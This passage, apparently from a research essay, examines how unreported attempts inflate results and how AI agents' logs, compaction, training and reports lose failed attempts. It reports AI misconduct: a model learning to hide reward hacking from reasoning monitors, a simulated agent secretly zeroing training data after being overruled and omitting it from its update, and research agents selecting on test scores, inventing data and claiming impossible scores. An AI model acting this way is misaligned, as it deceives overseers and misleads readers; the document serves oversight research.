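The researcher estimates the probabilities from the recorded runs. Suppose five runs scored 68, 69, 70, 71 and 74. The expected best score is 70.4 for one run, 71.5 for two and 72.9 for five, so someone who can do only two runs should not count on 74. The calculation must include the poor scores too. If the researcher had kept only the two best, the estimate for a single run would rise from 70.4 to 72.5.

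The number of trials can change which method looks better. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of a simple text classifier (logistic regression) and a neural network. The simple classifier had the higher expected score with fewer than about ten trials, and the neural network had the higher expected score with more. They also estimated that matching the published score of a well-known question-answering model would take 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor. The original paper had not reported the amount of tuning. This omission was common. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials.

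The formula assumes that each run is an independent random draw from the same range of settings. Dodge and colleagues make no claim about budgets larger than the number of runs recorded. An agent usually breaks the independence assumption because it looks at one result before choosing the next attempt. Its attempts are therefore not interchangeable, and shuffling their scores does not show what a shorter search would have found.

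Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is also too low on average. The formula in effect draws from the recorded runs with replacement, so it can pick the same run twice. For a budget of two, averaging the best score over every pair of different runs removes the bias. In the example, this raises the estimate from 71.5 to 71.8.

Even without this bias, the method does not show whether a high score reflects a better configuration or luck. For the 20 equally good configurations, the expected best score would rise from about 70% to more than 72% as the budget grew. To judge the winner, a reader also needs to know what score luck alone would have produced.

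### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Finance has a method that sets such a threshold. The Sharpe ratio measures an investment strategy by dividing its average return, above that of a safe investment, by the standard deviation of its returns. Analysts can try millions of strategies on past prices and report the best. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this by comparing the best strategy with the best that luck would produce among N worthless ones. The threshold is

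SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N e))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the N trials. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a proportion p of the standard bell curve's area to its left, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. The expression in square brackets approximates κₙ from the accuracy example. For 20 trials it gives 1.90, close to the exact 1.87.

The second step asks how clearly the winner's own ratio, SR, beats that threshold:

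DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ SR + (γ₄ − 1) SR² / 4)]

Φ(z) is the proportion of the bell curve below z, and T is the number of returns, such as one for each trading day. The Sharpe ratios are per period, so daily returns require daily ratios. γ₃ and γ₄ adjust for returns that don't follow a bell curve. γ₃ measures how lopsided the returns are, and γ₄ measures how often extreme values occur. The result is a number between 0 and 1 that works like one minus a p-value, so 0.95 corresponds to the usual threshold of 0.05.

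Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the method to an AI agent that invented stock-trading strategies. The software recorded every strategy the agent tested, so N came from the record rather than memory. After 102 trials, the best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks. The threshold for 102 trials was 1.21, and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, short of 0.95. On data from 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It returned 4.7% over those four years, while holding the stocks returned 40.8%.

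If the agent had reported the same strategy as its only attempt, the threshold would have been zero and the result above 0.999. The returns would have been identical, so a reader could not have found the problem by checking them.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but these were not, because the agent's 99 valid strategies used only 22 different combinations of market signals. Counting 102 trials therefore probably overstates the effective number and makes the threshold too strict. The later data are also inconclusive, because four years is a short time to measure a Sharpe ratio. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.80 to 1.14.

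The less data there is, the fewer strategies can be tried before one is likely to look good by chance. An article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, reproduced in Donoho's lecture material *STATS 207 L18* (2020), advises trying no more than 45 independent configurations on five years of data. With more than that, the best of a set of worthless strategies will probably have a Sharpe ratio of at least 1. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had only 139 test days and recorded 545 trials. Its threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 annualized, and none of its strategies came near it.

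The formula needs V as well as the number of trials, and V depends on the score of each trial. Most of the 545 trials had measured something other than a Sharpe ratio, so the study had to use a theoretical value for V. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), another trading study, estimated V from the only seven variants that could be rerun. All seven changed the rule for selling, although earlier trials had also varied the rule for buying and a limit on position size. A record of every trial's score, in the same units, would have made both approximations unnecessary.

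Gencay argues that the same accounting should apply outside finance, though the study does not test this. For a coding agent, reviewers would score the final patch on tests the agent never saw, and judge the result in light of how many patches the agent had tried on the visible tests.

### When omitted attempts do no statistical harm

Hidden attempts inflate a result only when luck affects the score and the researcher uses that same score to choose what to report. Retesting the best attempt on new data removes most of the problem. In the accuracy example, if the agent ran its best configuration on 1,000 new questions, the expected score would be 70%, however many configurations it had tried before. The new score would still have a standard error of 1.45 points, but it would be as likely to be too low as too high. Retesting also helps with significance tests. If a researcher runs twenty tests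 of methods that don't work, picks a significant result and repeats that test once on new data, the chance that they find a false positive and the repeat is also significant is 64% × 5%, or about 3%.

Hu and Tang ran a fresh test by scoring the first and the latest instruction on 64 questions that the model had never used for selection. The test took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search. It removed the average bias from the reported gains and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But many of the real gains were no bigger than 5.7 points, so a small fresh sample could correct the bias without showing whether a particular change had helped.

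If the agent tests its winner on the fresh data, rejects it because of the score, and then tests another attempt, it is selecting on the second set of questions too. After 20 such rounds, the best score has the same expected excess as before. A report that relies on a confirmation run should therefore give the number of confirmation runs, even if it omits everything before them.

Testing on new data won't reveal every fault. Gencay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's price movement, which no real trader could know. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the first set of data and 51.5 on the later set, and its deflated Sharpe ratio, which accounts for the number of trials, was 1.00. Counting the trials corrects for selection among valid tests, but it can't fix a test that uses future information.

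Some results, such as machine-checked proofs, are equally reliable however many attempts came before them, because software confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Failed attempts may still matter for other reasons. If an agent could not prove the theorem it was asked to prove and proved a weaker one instead, the person who asked will want to know, even though the weaker theorem is true. The number of attempts matters more when a program passes a set of tests, because the tests cover only some inputs. An agent that tries 20 patches may find one that passes the tests but fails on other inputs.

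Runs that crash for technical reasons don't count as draws either, because a run without a score can't be picked as the best. If 12 of the 20 configurations crash, the agent picks the best of eight, and the expected excess is 2.1 points instead of 2.7. In Wong's task of training a small language model, 70% of the 240 trials were invalid, so only about 72 count. Gencay followed the same rule with a second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and didn't count 20 malformed strategies because the software had rejected them before testing.

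This exception holds only if the failure has nothing to do with the score. If an agent stops a run because its interim score is low and logs it as a crash, the run still counts as a draw. The drug regulators' rule on aborted tests addresses the same risk. Crashes can also matter to a reader for non-statistical reasons, such as the cost of the work or the reliability of the software.

Finally, the excess may be too small to matter. With 100,000 test questions instead of 1,000, the expected excess from 20 independent scores is about 0.3 points. If the winner beats the previous method by 15 points, an excess of 2.7 points does not change the conclusion. Hidden attempts mislead most when the claimed improvement is small and the measurement is noisy.

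### Choices that leave only one attempt in the log

Even a complete list of attempts is not always enough to work out how much luck could explain. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes researchers who run only one analysis, but choose it after looking at the data and would have chosen another if the data had looked different.

Suppose a drug does nothing, and an agent looks for an effect in data on equal numbers of men and women. The agent plots both groups, sees a larger difference among the women, and runs a significance test at the 5% level on the women only. The log contains one test. But the agent would have tested the men if their difference had been larger, so its chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as if it had tested both groups and reported the better result. With twenty groups, the chance is 64%, and the log would still contain only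 one test.

Gelman and Loken write y for the data, T for the test and φ for the choices that define the analysis, such as which people to exclude and which groups to compare. Three of their cases differ in how much a count of attempts reveals:

| How the researcher chooses the analysis | Notation | Tests in a complete log | Does the count give the right n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the data | T(y; φ) | One | Yes |
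| After seeing the data, with no alternatives run | T(y; φ(y)) | One | No, it is too low |
| By running many and reporting the best | T(y; φ_best(y)) | All of them | Yes |

Their examples include two psychology papers, published in the same journal in 2013, that studied behaviour at different points of the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6 to 14 with all other days and reported an effect on the colour of women's clothes. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, left out the remaining days, and reported opposite effects on the politics of single and married women. Each choice of days was defensible, and each gave a significant result.

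The researchers behind the clothing study replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, drawn from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this but object that a single scientific hypothesis fits many statistical tests. An effect for red only, for pink only, or for students but not older women would also have supported the theory. They do not accuse the researchers of running tests until one worked. No record can prove what the researchers would have done with different data, so the argument depends on how plausible it is that they would have made the same choices. Gelman and Loken find this implausible, partly because researchers who had fixed every choice in advance could have registered the plan.

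Decisions about cleaning the data also affect what a reported result means. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, sees little difference between choosing which data to keep and choosing which test to run. An agent that removes three odd-looking values before running its only regression has chosen which data to keep, though the removal may appear in the log as routine preparation.

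Gelman and Loken still think it's reasonable to refine a hypothesis after seeing the results, as long as the researcher treats the finding as exploratory and doesn't take the p-value at face value. To support a stronger claim, the agent can write down its full analysis plan before it opens the data, so that the harness's log shows which came first.

Such a plan covers only the choices made after it. Gencay also tested a set of trading rules that the author already used, and counted them as a single pre-registered trial. The rules gained 34% on gold from 2007 to 2016, the decade in which they were developed, then lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, when holding gold would have gained 257%. The record began with the experiment, so it could not include any versions that the author had tried and dropped while developing the rules.

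With an agent, researchers can measure the effect of such choices directly, because they can run it again on different data. In the drug example, they could shuffle the labels that show who received the drug, which removes any real effect, and give the agent the shuffled data with the same instructions. They could repeat this a few hundred times, reshuffling each time. If the agent reported a significant effect in 30% of these runs, its actual false positive rate would be 30% rather than 5%, even if every log contained only one test.

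## Where attempts drop out between an agent's log and its report

The harness's log usually shows how many attempts the agent made to get a result, but most readers have only the report, and an attempt can drop out at several points between the two.

Take again the agent that has to speed up a slow search function. Suppose it first considers building an index and decides, in its reasoning, that this would take too long. It then adds the cache, sees a test fail, removes the cache and rewrites the loop. The cache can disappear from the account at six points:

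| Point of loss | What goes in | What comes out | Can the stored trajectory restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Reasoning, tool calls and tool output | Tool calls and output, with little or no readable reasoning | No, if the information was only in the reasoning |
| Files | Every version of the code | The final version and its diff | Usually, if the log has the full text of each edit |
| Compaction | The earlier messages | A summary of them | Yes, if the harness saved the messages first |
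| Selection | Many experiments and their scores | The best experiment | Only if the system also kept the logs of the others |
| Writing | Whatever the agent still has about the run | A short account | Yes, if somebody reads the log |
| Training | Reports and the scores that graders gave them | A model that writes more of the kind of report that scored well | It can restore the attempt, but not change the model's habit |

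### Reasoning and undone edits

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but the companies that run them don't always provide this text in readable form. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Compaction* describes an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" from earlier in a conversation. A harness can store the item and send it back to the model, but a person can't read it.

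In the example, the harness records the cache because adding it took a tool call. The agent considered the index only in its reasoning, so a log without the reasoning has no trace of it. The log may also lack the agent's reason for removing the cache, though the failing test makes that reason easy to guess here. If the agent had removed a cache that passed its tests, a reader could not tell whether it had noticed a flaw, preferred tidier code or run short of time.

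An agent can also lose access to reasoning that is still in its log. In a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Context editing*, the default was to remove the reasoning from all but the model's latest turn before the conversation reached the model, while the customer's software kept the full history. One turn can include many tool calls, so an agent would lose its earlier reasoning mainly when the user had sent further requests between the attempt and the report. It might then write the report without knowing why it had dropped an approach, though a person could find the reason in the log.

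The cache doesn't appear in the diff, but the tool call that created it usually contains its code, so a colleague with the log can rebuild it. Rebuilding it is harder when the agent changes files by running a script, because the log may have only the command and not the lines it changed. Removing the code doesn't always remove its effects. The agent may have installed a package for the cache or left stored answers on a server, and a reviewer who sees a clean diff has no reason to look for them.

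Whoever continues the work gets the files but may not get the log. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) test how much this matters by giving a second model the edited files with the full trajectory, a summary or neither.

### Compaction

Long runs need compaction because a model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also cites the drop in response quality as a conversation grows. The model writes the compaction summary itself.

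In its default prompt, Anthropic tells the model that the summary will replace the history and should let the model continue the task. Anthropic asks for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." AWS's *Compaction* gives the same default for Amazon's cloud service.

An agent could include the failed cache under "learnings", but the prompt doesn't mention failed attempts. The agent is also instructed to include what will help finish the task, which differs from what a reader will need to judge the result. An agent that is already rewriting the loop can finish without knowing about the failed cache.

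Other compaction instructions vary. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes a default compaction prompt in its model-testing software. *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, suggests a prompt for handing a session over to "another AI engineer". *Compact* is a user's instruction file for several coding agents.

| Instruction | What the summary should include | Does it name failed attempts? |
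|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default | Anything helpful, including the state, next steps and learnings | No |
| UK AISI, default | Task overview, current state, important discoveries, next steps, context to preserve | No |
| *Codex CLI Context Compaction*, suggested prompt | Current task, modified files, decisions and the reasons for them, blockers, next steps | No, though some could come under blockers or reasons |
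| *Compact*, user's file | Technical state, decisions, file paths, commands, blockers, failed attempts, validation status, next steps | Yes |

The user's file sensibly lists blockers and failed attempts separately, since a blocker is usually something still in the way. The cache stopped being a blocker when the agent removed it.

Developers can change these prompts, within limits. Anthropic suggests writing a new prompt when the default drops something a later turn needs. But the new prompt replaces the default, so a developer who writes only "list the failed attempts" loses the default's request for the current state and next steps. According to the guide, a custom prompt in Codex has no effect on models that OpenAI hosts, because OpenAI's servers write the summary.

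*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), an Anthropic tutorial, prints the summaries from a short run, so a reader can follow a failed attempt through two compactions. An agent working through five customer-support tickets got an error when it searched the help database under "shipping". It searched the billing and technical categories instead and found nothing specific to shipping. The first summary included the error, the substitute searches and their result. The second kept the error but not the substitute searches, so an agent with only that summary might well try them again.

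The omission did no harm in this run because the agent had already finished the shipping tickets. The tutorial also recommends discarding the detail and "keeping only completion summaries", which is reasonable for routine tickets. But the second summary was based only on the first summary and the messages after it, so anything the first had left out was already lost. A single run can't show how often compaction drops a failed attempt that somebody later needs.

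Whether anyone can recover the lost detail depends on how the harness stores the conversation. With Anthropic's automatic compaction, the application adds the summary to the end of its history, and the service ignores everything before it. The older messages remain in the history unless the developer deletes them. With compaction on demand, the application replaces the older messages with the summary, so it has to save a copy first to keep them. Because OpenAI's item is encrypted, a complete log would still contain the cache, but a reader could not check whether the agent still had that information when it wrote its report.

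### Selection before writing

Some research systems use one model to run experiments and another to write the paper. Suppose the first model runs 20 experiments and passes only the best-scoring one to the second. The second model can describe that experiment and its score accurately, but it can't mention the other 19, so readers won't know how much of the score is due to luck.

To fix this, the system's designer has to give the writing model a list of all 20 experiments with their scores. Telling the model to be thorough or honest will not work. A later checker needs the same list, because each experiment may have its own trajectory. If so, the winning experiment's trajectory would look like a run that worked the first time, and it might not mention the other 19.

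People also select between attempts. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, built a system of six agents to produce machine-learning papers and tried it on four ideas. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper that was accepted by a conference on AI-written research, which accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The two researchers ended most of the failed experiments themselves instead of sending them to the agent that was meant to revise them. Someone who read only the accepted paper would not know about the three failures, but Trehan and Chopra's case study describes them all.

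### Writing the report

In Trehan and Chopra's system, the agent that outlined the paper could see all the experimental output and the documents from every earlier stage, but it tended to rely on recent files and results and did not go back to the earliest versions of the idea and hypotheses. The resulting paper read like a list of experiments, without explaining why they were run. The writing stage therefore needs the full record, but having it is not always enough. The researchers had the coding agent write a log at the end of each session, which helped, although the growing number of files became another problem.

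The request for a report also affects what the report includes. In Navid's example, the user told the agent to process every ticket but did not ask for a closing report. The model ended its first compaction summary with an instruction to "give a brief final summary of all processed tickets". It had decided halfway through the work that its report would be brief, and the instruction did not mention failures. The second summary kept the word "brief" but added that the report should note the oddities the agent had flagged, which could include a failed search.

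A short report can still include failures. Navid also ran the agent without compaction, and its short closing message did include one sentence noting that the database had no shipping category.

A template can have the same effect as a request for brevity. If a team's pull request form has one heading for what changed and another for how the author tested it, the cache has no obvious place, and an agent can fill in both headings truthfully without mentioning it.

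An agent can also present giving up on an approach as a decision to switch to a better one. In one of Trehan and Chopra's experiments, the plan was to combine two specified methods, but the coding agent ran into computing limits with 1% of the training steps complete. It then announced a "new strategy", a simpler and more familiar method that it described as more efficient and in line with current research. A report that repeated this description would include the change of method but not the failure that led to it.

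Attempts that an agent leaves out when it writes its report are the easiest to recover, because the log still contains them. Someone has to read the log to find them, though, and the report is largely meant to save people from reading it.

### Training and the Gemini 4 Argon result

Developers train agents partly by scoring their answers and making the kinds of answers that score well more likely. Suppose a grader compares two reports on the rewritten loop, and only one describes the cache. If graders usually prefer the shorter and more confident report, the agent will gradually mention fewer failed attempts, even though nobody told it to leave them out.

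Yang and colleagues warn that a grader who accepts a stated success without checking the records rewards the report instead of the work. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model being trained to simulate the output of software tools began adding assurances of success to that output. The assurances raised its scores from a judge without making its predictions more accurate. The effect depends on the grader. In another test they cite, an AI judge compared real answers with fixed, persuasive ones unrelated to the question, and preferred the persuasive ones less than 1% of the time. Neither example involved failed attempts, so they support only the general point about graders.

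Google published a more relevant result in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by writing a program that works only on the test cases. The model could then improve its score by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

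Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of words related to hacking, fell by 61% over the run, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were not visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall.

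If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, every 100 shortcuts at the start became roughly 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The model was still mentioning most of its shortcuts, but someone who relied on its reasoning to find them would have wrongly concluded that it was taking fewer.

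This result is about reasoning and shortcuts rather than final reports and failed attempts. It also comes from a small run that was not part of any production model. For these reasons, 36.4% is not an estimate of how often reports leave out failures. The mechanism still applies to reports, because a model that loses points for writing something down can learn not to write it.

That pressure may well be stronger on reports, since graders read them routinely rather than by accident. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can't protect reports in the same way, because they have to train models to write clear and accurate ones, but they can have graders check reports against the trajectory and give credit for disclosed failures.

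### Brevity, lost memory or concealment

An agent may leave the failed cache attempt out of its report to keep it short, because it no longer has the information, or because the failure would make its work look worse. The report could be the same in all three cases.

Trehan and Chopra provide some evidence that agents leave out attempts because they forget them. As sessions went on, their agents lost track of earlier decisions and finished work, and sometimes implemented the same thing twice. An agent that was hiding an earlier attempt would have no reason to repeat it. But the same models consistently reported success despite clear failures, which forgetting explains less well.

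The clearest example of deliberate omission comes from a simulation in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which placed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional AI laboratory. The team planned to remove some of a model's internal representations through training, and the project lead had overruled the agent's objections. The agent secretly replaced the data for the removal with zeros, so the training ran normally but removed nothing. In its status update, the agent described a successful run and left out the replacement.

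Before posting the update, the agent considered in its reasoning whether to mention the zeros and decided not to, because "the instructions are to provide a summary of the operations". It had earlier reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team and that it should "intervene subtly", which suggests that the omission was not just a decision about what belongs in a summary. The agent disclosed the replacement only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved data.

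Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario, and Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20. The other ten models never did in 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues had searched for a scenario that would produce this kind of behaviour, and in 12 of its 20 runs Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. The agent was also hiding a forbidden action, which gave it a much stronger motive for leaving something out than a failed cache would. The study shows that an agent can leave something out deliberately, but not that ordinary omissions are deliberate.

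Another of their simulations shows how a request for brevity can make it hard to tell whether an agent is concealing something. The founder of a failing startup had paid himself $35,000, and an investor asked why the final payout looked low. The founder told an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to keep the reply short and friendly and not "get into the weeds". The agent had read the record of the payment, but its draft attributed the low payout to ordinary closing costs. It never wrote that it was helping to conceal anything. It may have been following the instruction to be brief, or it may have understood what the founder wanted to hide.

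Researchers could separate these explanations with a few experiments. The simplest is to check whether the attempt was still in the agent's context when it wrote the report. If compaction had removed the attempt and the agent's notes did not mention it, lost memory is enough to explain the omission. Asking the agent what else it tried also helps to identify lost memory, but it does not distinguish brevity from concealment, because an agent that was hiding something may still answer truthfully, as Gemini did.

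Researchers could test whether the agent left out the cache for lack of space by asking for a report twice as long, without mentioning failures in the request. If space was the reason, the cache should now appear. If the agent instead adds more detail about the loop, lack of space was not the reason.

Concealment should also depend on how bad a failure makes the agent look. Researchers could compare failures that matter equally to the reader, such as a test that failed because a server was down and one that failed because of the agent's own mistake. An agent that is only being brief should mention both about equally often. Researchers could also tell the agent, in a random half of the runs, that its score will depend on the report. If it mentions fewer of its own mistakes in those runs, the incentive to score well is affecting what it leaves out.

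The agent's reasoning is useful evidence when it contains a decision to hide something, but the absence of such a decision proves little. The provider may have withheld the reasoning, and Google's result shows that training can reduce what a model writes about its conduct without improving the conduct. Training could also lead a model to leave out failures that reflect badly on it without ever reasoning about whether to mention them. Experiments that vary the failure or the stakes can therefore show that an agent's omissions favour the agent, but not that it intended them to.

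## What research agents leave out of their papers

Some AI systems carry out a whole study, from the first idea to the finished paper. Researchers can compare such a paper with the code, logs and result files behind it, which they can rarely do with a paper written by people. In most of these comparisons, researchers look for false statements. A few also show how a system chose which experiments to report, and whether it disclosed that choice in the paper.

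### Choosing experiments by their test scores

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that write machine-learning papers. Each system tries several experiments and uses an automatic scoring step, called a reward function, to pick the most promising one.

Researchers normally fit machine-learning methods on a training set, choose between them on a validation set, and keep a test set for measuring the chosen method. If a system also uses test scores to choose, the chosen method's test score will usually be too high.

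To test whether the two systems did this, Luo and colleagues invented a task that could not have appeared in any model's training data. A method had to accept or reject sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, for example that a sequence must contain exactly three triangles. They collected 20 research projects from each system, with a log of every experiment. From each project they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores.

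They then copied each set of five experiments and reversed only the test scores. The experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score, and the one with the worst training and validation scores had the best. For each system, the scoring step chose ten times from each original set and ten times from each altered set, which gave 200 choices of each kind.

| Rank on training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
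|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores. If a system had ignored them, its two columns would match apart from chance. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked experiment from the original sets, but chose it about half the time once that experiment had the best test score. Agent Laboratory still chose the top-ranked experiment more often than any other. The difference may arise because Agent Laboratory scores each experiment separately, while The AI Scientist v2 compares all five at once.

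The altered sets are rather artificial. A careful researcher might avoid an experiment with a high validation score and a low test score because it looks as if something went wrong. But the reported score is too high whatever the reason for the choice. The 200 choices are ten repeats on each of 20 projects, so they provide less evidence than 200 separate projects would, though the shifts are too large for this to matter much.

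Luo and colleagues describe the scoring step as the point where a system decides which experiments to report. Their experiment examines that choice but doesn't measure how many of the experiments that weren't selected are mentioned in the papers, and a paper could in principle describe all five.

Both systems are now at least a generation old. Luo and colleagues kept the default models, except that they used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code for The AI Scientist v2. A newer model might choose differently, but part of the fault lies in the design, which gave the scoring step access to the test scores. A developer can prevent this kind of selection with any model by withholding the test scores until the system has made its choice.

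### Substitute datasets that the papers did not mention

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues checked whether the systems trained on the test answers. They flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test items, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that something was wrong. Each system did 20 runs.

Neither system trained on the test answers, but in seven of the 40 runs a system did not use the data as instructed. In one run with a ceiling of 70%, Agent Laboratory scored 71%. Its code had used only a subset of the data, and a small subset can contain fewer wrong labels by chance. In another run it invented a dataset, and the reason recorded in its log was faster training or prototyping. That run scored 66%, so the score alone would not have raised suspicion. Neither run's paper mentioned the change of data.

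The AI Scientist v2 used a subset of the dataset or invented data in five runs. It scored 80.3% in one, 97.5% in another and 100% in the other three. Only some of its papers disclosed this. A score of 100% was impossible on the real test set because at least a fifth of the labels were wrong, but readers could recognize this only if they knew about the wrong labels.

These papers did not mention that the systems had abandoned the test on the full dataset that the user had asked for. This kind of omission does more damage than leaving out a failed variant, because it changes what the reported score measures. Luo and colleagues suggest that the systems' internal feedback favours quick solutions with high scores and does not enforce the planned procedure. If so, a system may have had no record of departing from the plan when it wrote the paper.

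### Tests that found restraint

Trying one analysis after another until a result is significant is called p-hacking. Luo and colleagues tested for a similar practice with accuracy scores instead of p-values. They gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy, one weighted toward sequences with many shapes and the other toward sequences with many colours. They placed wrong labels in the test set so that one measure came out lower. When the wrong labels targeted colour, for example, a simple method scored 66.6% on the shape-weighted measure and 61.6% on the colour-weighted one. A system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher score.

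Neither system did this consistently. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether its score was the higher or the lower. When the instructions listed the colour-weighted measure first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 runs and only the shape-weighted one in three. The shape-weighted score was more flattering in those three runs, but three are too few to establish a preference.

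The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs. In two runs it reported only the shape-weighted measure, although the noise had lowered it. In the other 16 it reported something else instead, such as its training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but readers of those 16 papers would still not see the measures the user had specified.

The systems also had to choose four of 20 datasets that varied in difficulty. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across the five levels of difficulty when it had no other information. When the list also gave the best earlier score on each dataset, the share of easy datasets among its choices rose from 18% to 47%.

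That preference would make a new method look better without leaving any failed runs to disclose. The system chose its datasets before running anything, so a complete list of its experiments would contain no poor scores on the hard ones. Gelman and Loken's argument about analyses that researchers choose after looking at the data also applies here, although the system looked at other people's scores rather than its own.

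### Reporting the best run for each dataset

More recent agents have also selected their best results. InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, measures whether agents can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently found. That technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and the agents' models had never seen the paper that introduced it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers its title question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" and reports that the best attempts reached 15% of SDPO's improvement, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments.

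*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the full InnovationEval report, which found that agents did many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Once the evaluator removed the selection that fell outside the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained.

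Picking the best run separately for each dataset inflates a method's average score more than picking the one run with the best average. Suppose an agent trains the same method ten times on each of five datasets, and the scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs is on average 3.1 points too high on each dataset, so the average over the five datasets is also 3.1 points too high. Picking the run with the best average would inflate the score by only 1.4 points, because good and bad luck partly cancel when each run is averaged over the five datasets.

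Each score in such a report comes from a real run, but no single run produced all of them. A reader who assumes one trained model achieved every score will expect too much of the method, and can discover the mistake only from a full list of runs.

The agents' transcripts show that they were aware of the practice, so they probably noticed that they were selecting. They may not have meant to mislead anyone, since an agent could know that it had picked the best runs and regard this as normal, or mention it briefly and think that was enough. This evidence of selective reporting is still stronger than that from Luo and colleagues' experiment, because it covers what agents told their readers as well as what they chose.

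Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. The original authors graded the agents' papers and, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, rejected both.

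Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and a grade for scientific progress doesn't measure how fully a paper reports its dead ends. The method could still be useful for studying omissions, because people who have spent months on a question have probably tried some of the same approaches as the agent and can ask why a paper never mentions an obvious one.

### Integrity checks on 135 papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, checked many more papers. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, supplied 15 papers from their own fields, each with an unpublished idea for a follow-up. The subjects ranged from plasma physics to quantum computing. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 submissions. The agents had no time limit, and the software restarted them up to five times if they stopped before finishing.

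Each submission consisted of a paper, the code and the execution logs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an automated judge, compared them using a list of integrity questions, such as whether the numbers in the paper traced back to the logs. The agents' instructions included all these requirements. A submission had to satisfy every item to pass.

Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. The other six agents had no passes. Lee and colleagues sorted the problems in the 114 failed submissions into seven overlapping categories:

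| Problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper falsely claims completed work | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the baseline's results | 15 |
| The code contains fixed values presented as computed results | 2 |

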